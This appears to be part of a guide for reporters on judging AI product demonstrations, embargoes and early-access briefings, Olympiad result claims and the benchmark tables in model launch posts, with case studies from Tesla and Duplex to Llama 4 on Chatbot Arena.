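Tesla's self-driving film of October 2016 left out the failures. Its opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports later testimony about the filming by Ashok Elluswamy, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The car followed a fixed route that Tesla had mapped in 3D. Drivers took over during test runs, and a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said that the film was meant to portray "what was possible to build into the system", rather than what customers could get in 2016. Vinyals defended the Gemini film in much the same way.

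Outsiders couldn't tell whether the recordings in Google's Duplex demonstration were complete. In May 2018 Google played phone calls in which an AI assistant booked a haircut and a restaurant table, and described them as conversations between "a fully automatic computer system and real businesses". Axios' *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018) noted that neither business gave its name when answering. Axios called more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and all of them gave their names immediately. Google wouldn't identify the businesses, even in confidence, or say whether it had edited the calls. PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* later added to its headline that someone had found the restaurant and that there had been edits.

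A year later, outsiders could test the service. Google told the reporters of The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) that people started about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of the rest, so about 64% were fully automatic. The reporters made four bookings, and people handled three of them. This is only weak evidence against Google's figures, because even if they were right, a sample of four would include at most one fully automatic call about 14% of the time. Duplex made the other call by itself and coped well with an unexpected question about children. The ability was real, but the service depended on people far more than the recordings had suggested.

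Shy Kids, a Canadian team with early access to OpenAI's video generator, Sora, used it to make "Air Head", a 2024 short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head. To judge the film as a demonstration of Sora, viewers needed to know how much of the output people had repaired. Patrick Cederberg, who did the post-production, explained the work in fxguide's *Actually using SORA* (2024). Sora sometimes put a face on the balloon or made it the wrong colour, which had to be corrected. The team also changed the speed of many clips and created one camera movement by cropping.

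Cederberg guessed that the team had generated 300 times as much footage as it used, but warned that his maths was bad. He also spoke of hundreds of clips of 10 to 20 seconds. Five hundred clips of 15 seconds would be about 80 times the length of the film, so 300 may be too high, but the team clearly discarded nearly all of its footage. OpenAI's *Sora* (2024) now states that the artists edited the videos and could modify what Sora had generated. Futurism reported at the time that OpenAI had presented the film without such a disclaimer, so the company may have added it later. Even with all the repairs, it was remarkable that three people made the film in about two weeks.

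Cognition's demonstration of Devin, a coding agent, depended on the choice of task. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could do "real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. The website 80 Level reported that "road damage" was visible in the search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a particular kind of job. The customer wanted instructions for running existing software, but Devin wrote code instead. It also fixed an error in a file it had created. Devin took many hours, while a critic on YouTube answered the customer's actual question in about 30 minutes.

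The launch post also contained a much better guide to Devin's abilities than the film. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the problems on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, against a previous best of 1.96%. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) reports that outside users later gave Devin 20 tasks of their own, with three successes, 14 failures and three inconclusive results. The tasks were different, so the close match between 13.86% and three in 20 is partly luck. But anyone who had believed the benchmark score and ignored the film would have been about right. People who dismissed the launch because of the film could easily have missed Devin's sevenfold improvement on the previous best score.

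### Demonstrations since 2025

A Google advert for the 2025 Super Bowl may have shown something that never happened. In it, Gemini appeared to write website copy for a Wisconsin cheese shop, including a claim that gouda makes up 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. A Google executive told critics that this was "not a hallucination" because several websites gave the figure, but the company later edited it out of the advert, according to Fortune (2025). Gizmodo then found that the text had been on the shop's website since 2020, so Gemini had apparently not written it.

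Companies have good reasons to edit. Product films are advertising, and few people would sit through every pause. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* recalls that Amazon demonstrated a new Echo device live in 2023, and that the slow responses made it look poor. Meta's live demonstration of its smart glasses in September 2025 went worse. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg's AI glasses live demo fails spectacularly at major tech event* reported that a chef asked the AI assistant what to do first, and it kept skipping ahead in the recipe.

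Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that the chef's spoken command had started the assistant on every pair of glasses in the building, and that together they overloaded the server (quoted in Tom's Guide's *Meta Ray Ban Display fail*). Rehearsals hadn't revealed the problem, he said, because fewer people were there. If Bosworth was right, the failure was poor evidence about the glasses. A success would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because Meta had sent the traffic to a separate development server. According to Meta (2025), the display glasses went on sale 13 days after the event, with demonstrations in shops, so customers could soon try them for themselves.

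Apple's demonstrations have come somewhat closer to showing what its products really do. In June 2024 it presented a more capable Siri in polished videos, and that autumn it advertised the new features. It delayed them in March 2025 and later agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit, without a finding of wrongdoing, MacRumors reported in *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action Over Delayed Siri* (2026). At Apple's June 2026 event, many of the demonstrations showed a person using a phone while a second camera filmed the response. *Apple's WWDC AI demos looked more real after $250M false ad settlement* (2026) calls these far more convincing than the 2024 videos, but they were still recordings. They gave viewers a better idea of what the phone received and how it responded, but not of how many attempts Apple had needed. By 26 October 2026, more than two years after the first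 videos, Apple had released the new Siri and was extending it to more languages.

Some recent claims concern work that takes too long for any audience to watch. In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, wrote that AI agents had spent a week building a web browser without human intervention, and that it "kind of works". His post got over six million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026). Developers were mostly unconvinced, and one consultant took the browser as proof that AI agents can produce broken software on a large scale, as Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* recounts. Yet the developer Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, noted that he had only just predicted an AI-built browser by 2029. Truell's claim was modest, and even a half-working browser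 was a sign of fast progress.

The biggest change for outsiders is that they can often use a model on the day they see its demonstration video. Google showed Gemini Ultra before the public could try it, and OpenAI publicised the Sora film "Air Head" while only selected testers could use the model. The launch video for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, came out with the model. A company that expects customers to try the same tasks has more reason to show results they can reproduce.

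Outsiders who try the task themselves should repeat it and count the failures. A model with a 10% success rate will succeed about twice in 20 attempts, so two or three failures don't prove the film was fake. If all 20 attempts fail, the success rate is probably below 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Outsiders should also check that the company used the same version of the model and similar settings, since otherwise the failures may be weak evidence about the system in the film.

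## Working with embargoes, early access and private briefings

Journalists sometimes get to try a model, or hear about it in detail, before the public can. In return they accept conditions, most often an embargo.

### How an embargo works

The source makes an offer, usually by email, to reporters it has chosen. Those who accept the terms get the material, which might be a paper, a briefing or a login to an unreleased model. They can all publish from the same minute, called the lift time. Anyone who publishes earlier risks getting nothing in advance next time. Scientific journals punish offenders this way, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Science highlighted by journalism*. Reporters should settle the terms before they see anything, because they have little to bargain with afterwards.

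An embargo shouldn't bind anyone who never agreed to it, but sources don't always respect that. According to Embargo Watch's *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to*, the Journal of the American Medical Association blacklisted Pat Anstett in 2002 for a story about a forthcoming study, although the story came from independent reporting.

Science reporters have used embargoes since the 1920s, and the usual argument for them is accuracy. If everyone publishes at the same time, a reporter can spend several days reading a paper and calling experts without worrying that a rival will publish first. The journalist Vincent Kiernan, who wrote a book against the system, doubts this helps much. In an essay published by APS, a scientific society, he points out that reporters cover Supreme Court decisions, tax bills and plane crashes without an embargo. He also thinks a reporter given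 a week will often fit the story around other work and make the same mistakes as one given a day.

Kiernan's argument against embargoes is weaker for AI. A court publishes its whole decision, so a fast reader can judge it the same afternoon, but nobody can judge a model from its launch post. Trying one task 20 times and counting the failures takes hours. An embargo can give reporters that time if the company provides the model and not just a description of it.

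His other complaint is that embargoes lead every outlet to run the same story on the same day, whether or not it is important. German researchers compared 715 papers that journals had promoted in embargo emails with other papers from the same journals. After four years, the promoted papers averaged 114.8 mentions on Twitter, against 24 for the others, and 26.3 citations, against 14.6. Editors presumably promoted papers they expected to attract attention, so the emails can't explain all of the difference. But an older study, also described by Pesquisa FAPESP, suggests that coverage itself increases citations. Medical papers that The New York Times reported on got 70% more citations than those that didn't make the news, except during a strike, when the newspaper printed its stories but didn't distribute them.

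Early access is also a favour, and the source decides who gets it. In January 2016 the California Institute of Technology told only a dozen reporters in advance about evidence for a ninth planet. Pallab Ghosh of the BBC complained that everyone else on a news deadline had no chance to speak to the researchers or find independent views, according to Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*. Whether or not such favours lead to kinder coverage, they determine who can write a well-informed story on the first day.

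### When the source forbids calls to outside experts

Under an ordinary embargo, a reporter can show the material to an expert who also agrees to keep it secret. A "close-hold" embargo forbids this, so the reporter gets extra time but can't use it to check the story with anyone independent, which removes the best reason for having an embargo.

In January 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) barred reporters from seeking outside comment on new medical device rules while the news was under embargo. When a reporter asked whether the agency really meant this, a press officer replied that it went "without saying". Ivan Oransky, who runs the blog Embargo Watch, wrote that such terms turn journalists into stenographers. The Association of Health Care Journalists also objected, and in June the FDA published a policy that explicitly let reporters seek outside comment if the outsider agreed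 to uphold the embargo.

The FDA then broke its own policy, as the journalist Charles Seife found from documents he obtained for Scientific American under freedom of information law. In February 2014 it invited ten reporters to a close-hold briefing on an advertising campaign. The agency wrote in an internal plan that the briefing would give it "an opportunity to shape the news stories". After the embargo lifted, only NPR and CNN included fresh reaction from outside the agency. NPR published hours after the others, and CNN added the reaction in an update.

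Two months later the FDA did the same with its rules on electronic cigarettes. NPR's reporter, Rob Stein, told officials that his editors were uncomfortable with the ban and asked for some leeway. The FDA refused, and he went to the briefing anyway. That afternoon the agency apparently heard that someone had tried to arrange an interview with a member of Congress. It emailed all the reporters, threatening to exclude violators from future briefings.

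The February stories don't prove that the ban on outside calls made much difference, because an advertising campaign might have received bland coverage without any embargo. A clearer case came the same year from the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, which gave a dozen reporters early news of an apparent detection of gravitational waves from the early universe. The reporters could speak only to scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre gave them a list it had chosen, with theorists but no experimentalists. The signal actually came from cosmic dust, and only an experimentalist was likely to spot the mistake. Michael Lemonick, who had covered the story for Time, said he "felt like a fool".

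Nobody knows how common close-hold embargoes are, because the reporters who accept them rarely say so. Jason Young, a senior FDA press official, made sure before he left that the agency would stop using them, according to MercatorNet's *Manipulating science news*. In AI, a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can have the same effect, because someone who can't reveal that a model exists can't easily ask an expert about it.

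### GPT-2 and the "robot apocalypse"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short text with several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a small version but withheld the full model, saying people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It had emailed selected journalists under an ordinary embargo, according to The Next Web, and the stories appeared together on 14 February. The digital rights group EFF says a few journalists also got access to the full model.

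Outside researchers apparently didn't get to see OpenAI's large model. Matt Gardner complained on Twitter that journalists had seen it but no researchers he knew of had, and he accused OpenAI of deliberately creating a sensation. EFF made much the same complaint. It argued that nobody could tell how advanced or frightening the model was, because OpenAI had shown it to reporters without even arranging for them to discuss it with independent experts.

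One headline about GPT-2 read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". The Next Web thought most of the reporting under such headlines was quite thorough, and it partly blamed OpenAI's email, which had mixed news about the model with a discussion of whether anyone should release such models. OpenAI had said it wasn't sure GPT-2 was safe to release and described its decision as an experiment, but headline writers presented GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI's 2026 statement that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra is easy to misread in the same way.

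Many researchers wrongly dismissed GPT-2 as nothing special. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) agreed that it was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. But Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind it, thought it did something fundamentally new, and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. He estimated that copying it would cost up to about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. That would give people some time to prepare, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to spread disinformation.

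OpenAI released a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in May 2019, a larger one in August and the full model in November. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure overstates what the model could do by itself. OpenAI also reported that automatic detectors were right more than 90% of the time, but it thought they would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The worry about fake text therefore had some basis, although these findings did not make GPT-2 itself a catastrophe.

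OpenAI's defenders say the delay in releasing GPT-2 started a useful debate about when to publish AI research. An account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the debate a step in the right direction. It said people working on AI policy mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision, even if GPT-2 wasn't especially risky, while many machine-learning researchers saw it as a publicity stunt that made results harder to verify. The debate had some practical effect, since at least two other teams released their text generators in stages.

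But OpenAI could have started the same debate without leaving researchers out. By August it was working with four outside research organisations that were studying the unreleased full model. If it had done this in February, reporters could have called people who had tested GPT-2 and might have corrected both the alarm and the dismissal on the first day.

### Two gold medals at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

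The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that one of its unreleased models had solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

| | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
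|---|---|---|
| Score | 35 out of 42 | 35 out of 42 |
| Announcement | Monday 21 July | Saturday 19 July |
| Graders | The Olympiad's coordinators | Three former medallists engaged by OpenAI, who had to agree |
| Special preparation | Extra training, a collection of good solutions, and general hints | None for the Olympiad, according to OpenAI |
| Solutions published | Yes | Yes |

Google emphasised its official grading. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote that coordinators had used the same criteria as for students, and quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score. But according to a note at the end of the announcement, the review did not cover Google's system or process. Dolinar said more bluntly in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the Olympiad couldn't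 validate how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

The official graders confirmed that Google's proofs were correct, but any good mathematician could also have checked this, because both companies had published their solutions. The graders could not confirm that a model had produced the proofs unaided within the time limit. Readers had to trust both companies about that, the more surprising part of the claim.

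People who worked at the event were uneasy about the word "official". A volunteer grader, in *IMO 2025* (2025), called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". At a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of one AI company had brought laptops over to graders and asked them to mark its solutions immediately. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* explains why this falls short of normal marking, in which coordinators use a confidential marking scheme, hear from team leaders, and consult each other to keep marks consistent. Neither author named the company, and Dolinar did confirm Google's score.

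The coordinator also pointed out that a student's score on a problem is published even if it is zero. A company that did badly could have said nothing, and outsiders would never have known it had tried.

The companies also disagreed about when they were allowed to announce their results. Willison put their statements side by side in a post. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said the Olympiad's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said a board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had requested a later date.

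A coordinator contradicted Brown, saying that OpenAI had posted before the closing ceremony and calling this "rude and inappropriate", according to *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. The volunteer grader remembered the post coming within an hour after the students received their medals, which fits Brown's account better. Accounts also differ on how long the official participants had to wait. Some said a week and others ten days, according to Jackson (2025) in *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*. Harmonic, another AI company, planned to announce on 28 July. Google had also prepared for the agreed date but moved its announcement forward after OpenAI's, and Hassabis said it had permission.

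Hassabis and Brown may both have been telling the truth. About two months earlier, the Olympiad had invited OpenAI to enter a version of the contest in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language, so it was not among the companies that cooperated with the organisers and may never have received the longer request. According to the coordinator's post, no formal agreement governed the AI entries. OpenAI probably didn't break a promise, but it could easily have asked what the other companies had agreed to.

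OpenAI got the first two days of attention, and the companies that had agreed to wait got less. The volunteer grader complained that the news then focused on AI instead of the students. An embargo works badly when a competitor hasn't joined it, because everyone who keeps to it risks announcing second.

None of this was a good reason to doubt that AI had become very good at Olympiad problems. In the discussion under the coordinator's post, a reader who had checked three solutions from each company thought all six would probably get full marks. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, reported perfect scores. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) says that firms got the problems that year only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit answers to the organisers within a time limit. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems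 to four leading models and said they all scored 42 out of 42. People who had dismissed OpenAI's 2025 result because it was unofficial would have been badly surprised.

Organisers of other contests learned from the argument. The minutes of a July 2025 meeting of the informatics olympiad (IOI, 2025) record a member's warning about the backlash over AI at the mathematics contest. IOAI's *Rules & Format*, which governs the new AI track of the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, covers how the organisers evaluate entries and publish the results. Such rules protect readers as well as students, because they make it harder for a company to decide afterwards whether its score counts.

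### Early access for developers and creators

Companies also offer early access to people who aren't reporters but have large audiences. In *Previewing GPT-5*, Willison (2025) described how OpenAI invited him and four other developers to its headquarters for a "preview event" a couple of weeks before the model's launch in August 2025. He had to sign an NDA and a waiver that let OpenAI use video of him. The developers were paid to spend a couple of hours trying the new models while a professional crew filmed them, and OpenAI put the film on YouTube.

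Under these terms, OpenAI's film was promotional, since the company chose the guests and decided what to keep. Willison's blog was more useful as evidence, because he could write what he liked there and disclosed the arrangement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Met With Mixed Reviews, Confusion in First Day* (2025) quoted him calling GPT-5 his "new favorite model" and reported that people with early access had praised the model with caveats. Without the mention of early access, readers might have taken him for an ordinary customer.

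Theo Browne, another of the five, fared worse. He praised GPT-5, and when many users then disliked it, people called him a shill. According to *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he replied that the released GPT-5 was not the same as the one he had tested. That is quite possible, since *GPT-5s Are Alive* notes that it was often unclear which version of GPT-5 people were reacting to, because ChatGPT switched between several, and that OpenAI changed usage limits and the switching system soon after the launch. An early reviewer can honestly describe a product that customers never get.

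In August 2026 OpenAI went further and took influencers on what The Verge's *How an OpenAI influencer trip backfired* quotes as its "first ever brand trip". The guests went to a summer camp-themed retreat in New York's Hudson Valley to test and promote a new work tool, according to Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’*. They were apparently surprised when their followers criticised them. Videos made on such terms are best treated as advertising. They can show what the tool looks like, but a guest invited to promote it is unlikely to dwell on its failures.

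Private briefings can have much better terms. A week after GPT-5 came out, OpenAI invited journalists to dinner with Sam Altman and other executives. The conversation was on the record, so the journalists could quote the executives by name. The newsletter Platformer opened its report by disclosing that the writer's boyfriend worked at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which let readers consider whether the relationship had affected the article.

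### What a reporter can do

A reporter should refuse any ban on outside comment, and any requirement to use only experts from the company's list. The FDA's 2011 policy offers an alternative, which lets reporters consult anyone who agrees to keep the embargo. Kiernan thinks journalists should abandon embargoes altogether, and calls them "velvet handcuffs" in National Geographic's *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* The columnist Megan McArdle, quoted in Physics Today's *Critics condemn restrictions forced on science media* (2016), considers ordinary embargoes reasonable and good for the public, and objects only to the close-hold kind. For AI, McArdle's position seems better, provided that reporters get real time to use the model before the embargo lifts, since an hour's notice of a launch post doesn't justify many concessions.

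A reporter who objects alone may get nowhere, as Stein found when he asked the FDA for leeway. The Association of Health Care Journalists got a written policy from the FDA within months. The agency later broke it, but Seife could then hold the agency to what it had written. Large outlets that want better terms from AI companies would do well to ask together.

The gravitational waves story suggests calling the person most likely to find the mistake that would invalidate the claim. For a test score, that is someone who runs similar tests, and for a claim about danger, it is a specialist in that danger. With GPT-2, a reporter needed a language researcher, who could say how little the method had changed, and an expert on disinformation, who could say whether cheap fake text mattered. Before calling them, the reporter should ask the company which version of the model it is showing and whether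 customers will get the same one.

Reporters can tell readers the terms of their access in one sentence. In her article on electronic cigarettes, Sabrina Tavernise of The New York Times wrote that the FDA had barred journalists from talking to industry or public health groups before the formal release. No other outlet mentioned this. An FDA official emailed her to complain about the "swipe", and she apologised, so even a brief disclosure can strain a reporter's relationship with a source. Reporters covering an AI launch should disclose in a sentence who gave them early access, whether the company paid for anything, how long they used the model, and whether any independent expert had tried it.

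The last choice is when to publish. Casey Newton wrote in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* that the worst day to review a model is the day it comes out, because the reviewer doesn't know enough yet. In February 2014, NPR delayed its story by a few hours, which was enough time to get an outside view. But people who have read an alarming headline may never see a sober follow-up. A reasonable compromise is to publish a short report when the embargo lifts, covering what the company claims and what nobody has checked, and to save any verdict until outsiders have used the model. If the company is withholding the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, waiting a week may add little, and the reporter might as well spend the embargo looking for one of the few selected people who have tried it.

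## Reading the benchmark results published at a launch

A launch post usually has a table of scores, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Readers can judge the table fairly well before any outsider has run a test, mostly from the footnotes, the blank cells and the benchmarks dropped since the previous launch.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* includes a typical example. Its table covers 14 benchmarks and compares Fable 5.2, which went on sale on 9 November 2026, with two other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. In ten of the rows, readers can compare Fable 5.2 itself with at least one other company's model:

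| Benchmark | Subject | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Lead over the better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 6.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Coding | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 4.4 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% | −2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% | 6.5 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Using a computer | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% | 7.8 |
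| RoboDojo Sim | Robotics | 64.9% | 29.8% | blank | 35.1 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 66.1% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 4.3 |
| Remote Labor Index | Knowledge work | 41.3% | 20.8% | blank | 20.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard questions from many fields | 74.2% | 57.2% | blank | 17.0 |
| Chartography | Reading charts | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% | 0.9 |

### Rows that came and went

It helps to compare the table with the company's previous one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, had seven benchmarks. The November table included three of them, a newer version of a fourth, and ten new rows. It no longer included Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDPval-AA v2 or CursorBench.

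Among the tests missing from Fable 5.2's launch results, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, stands out. Anthropic had reported 55.8% for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published the same week, listed 57.9% for OpenAI's new model. So Anthropic knew how to run the test, and a rival had just passed its score. The scores were also far too low for Anthropic to call the test saturated. Saturation was its reason for planning to drop GPQA Diamond, where Mythos 5 had scored 94.1%, according to the magazine R&D World. Anthropic may have preferred the two newer coding tests, but a reader who cares about this kind of coding should look for the missing score in the system card before assuming that Fable 5.2 leads.

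A company can also keep reporting a benchmark but drop the less flattering score. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld with partial credit for unfinished tasks, but only 41.7% under strict scoring. The November table has only partial-credit scores. Someone who sees Fable 5.2's 89.3% might think AI has nearly mastered using a computer, although the strict score could be much lower.

The table gives two results for AA-Briefcase, one from a marking scheme and one from head-to-head comparisons. Fable 5.2 wins on the marking scheme, but the cheaper Opus 5.5 wins the comparisons by 1800 points to 1785. Because Anthropic published both results, readers can see that the winner depends on the scoring method.

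### Missing rivals and blank cells

GPT-6 Astra was a fair choice of rival on 9 November because it was OpenAI's best public model. Eight days later, OpenAI announced its replacement in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) then ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, although Fable 5.2 stayed first overall. Readers should check the date of a table before using it to say who leads.

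Google's column is blank in seven of the 14 rows and OpenAI's in three. In September, Anthropic explained in a footnote that one set of scores was blank because the makers of OSWorld had changed the tasks, so rivals' published scores were no longer comparable. Without a footnote like that, readers can't tell whether the rival did well or nobody ran the test. Where both rivals' scores are missing, as for protein design, the row can show progress over earlier Claude models but not how Claude compares with its rivals.

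### Where the rivals' scores came from

A company can run a rival's model itself or copy the score that the rival published. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic ran its own model in its own harness and took competitors' figures from their published materials, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026). The advantage of copying for the reader is that the rival had every reason to get a good score. But the two models ran in different harnesses, and a harness alone can move a score by several points. If the company runs both models, it can keep the conditions the same, but it may not try as hard to get the best out of its competitor's model.

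Readers can often tell whether a company tested a rival's model itself or reused published scores by comparing the two companies' tables. Anthropic's figures for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam match OpenAI's to the decimal, so Anthropic probably copied them or used the same public leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic gave GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, higher than the 64.6% OpenAI had reported, so it clearly didn't handicap its rival there. But the 3.5-point difference is more than half of Fable 5.2's lead.

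That difference soon mattered, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the model had beaten GPT-6 Astra by nine points on this benchmark and set a new high, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). A nine-point gain puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 73.6%, just below Fable 5.2, if measured from 64.6%, but at 77.1%, well above Fable 5.2, if measured from 68.1%.

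### Effort, attempts and the model on sale

Models usually do better when they use more computing power on a task, so a results table should give the effort settings. Anthropic's scores are for each model's highest available effort unless marked otherwise. On FrontierCode, Gemini 4 Carbon's score is marked as medium effort, so Fable 5.2's eight-point lead over it may be partly due to the settings. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, which lets it choose the best of several results.

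The highest setting can also be expensive. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Many customers would care more about the cost than the 5.5 points.

The number of attempts can change a result just as much. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If each of Sol's attempts had had an independent 55.9% chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% within four, so it must have failed many tasks almost every time. A four-attempt score is useful to someone who can recognise a correct answer, but it overstates how well the model will do for someone who runs it once.

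Readers also need to know whether they can buy the model behind each score. In the two cybersecurity rows and the protein row, Anthropic's first column switches from Fable 5.2 to Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users. According to a footnote, the companies' scores on one of these tests, CyScenarioBench, come from different tasks, so Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and the 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber aren't directly comparable.

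In the other rows, Anthropic tested Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, which is how customers get it. Safeguards can lower a score. R&D World reported that Fable 5 refused 20.9% of its attempts on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and scored 84.3%, against 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards. With safeguards on, Fable also passes some requests to weaker Claude models, which can make it unclear which model a score measures. OpenAI pointed out that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam leaves out nine tasks for this reason.

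### Leads smaller than the error

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks a model might face, so every score has a standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The coding test DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum. For a model that solves 74% of them, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 113), or about four percentage points. OpenAI's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7%. That difference amounts to fewer than two tasks, which is too small to be a reason for choosing one model over the other.

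For Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic gave a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model in September. If each model's standard error is four points, the standard error of the difference between two models is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. Fable 5.2's lead of 6.5 points over GPT-6 Astra is only slightly larger. If the two models were equally good, Fable 5.2 would still lead by at least that much about one time in eight. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because both models faced the same tasks and some of the luck cancels out. But Fable 5.2's gain of 22 points over Fable 5.1 is nearly four standard errors, so that improvement was almost certainly real.

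Averages across many tests can be fragile too. *Position* (Oh, 2026) compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. It checked whether the model with the better average had a lead that was more than tiny compared with the variation between tasks, won more than 60% of the tasks, and would still be ahead if a fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, the leading model failed at least one of these checks. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where companies are most likely to claim first place.

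Fable 5.2 does well on the second question because it beats GPT-6 Astra in all ten rows above, but Anthropic chose the rows. A careful reader on 9 November could have concluded that Fable 5.2 was well ahead on remote work and hard academic questions, and probably ahead on coding. It was roughly level with Gemini 4 Carbon on business workflows and chart reading. Its robotics lead was enormous, but Anthropic had run that test internally. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis also ranked Fable 5.2 first in its index.

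A company may claim more when it introduces a model than its benchmark table supports. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Lower on the same page, it reported a score of 61.2 for the model on Artificial Analysis' index, behind three Claude models with 62.1, 63.1 and 65.7. OpenAI deserves credit for including that row, which let readers who reached the table correct the headline themselves.

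### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, and promoted one of them, Maverick, with its score on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and chooses the better one or declares a tie. Visitors can ask anything, so there is no fixed set of answers for a company to train its model on.

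The Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that is also common in sport and online gaming. It assumes that each AI model has a strength, π, and that the probability of model A beating model B is

π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points, so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

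A leaderboard based on head-to-head votes can rank two models that were never compared directly. If model A beats model B 64% of the time, the odds are about 1.78 to 1. If B beats model C just as often, the odds that A beats C are 1.78 × 1.78, or about 3.16 to 1, which means A should win 76% of the time. This works only if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs and the models are linked through shared opponents.

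Meta released one version of Maverick but gave Arena voters another, labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which it had customised to appeal to them. After complaints, the Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests so that people could read the answers, and said it would add the released version. It also said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The word "experimental" was a clue, but readers couldn't tell from it that the Maverick they could download was a different model.

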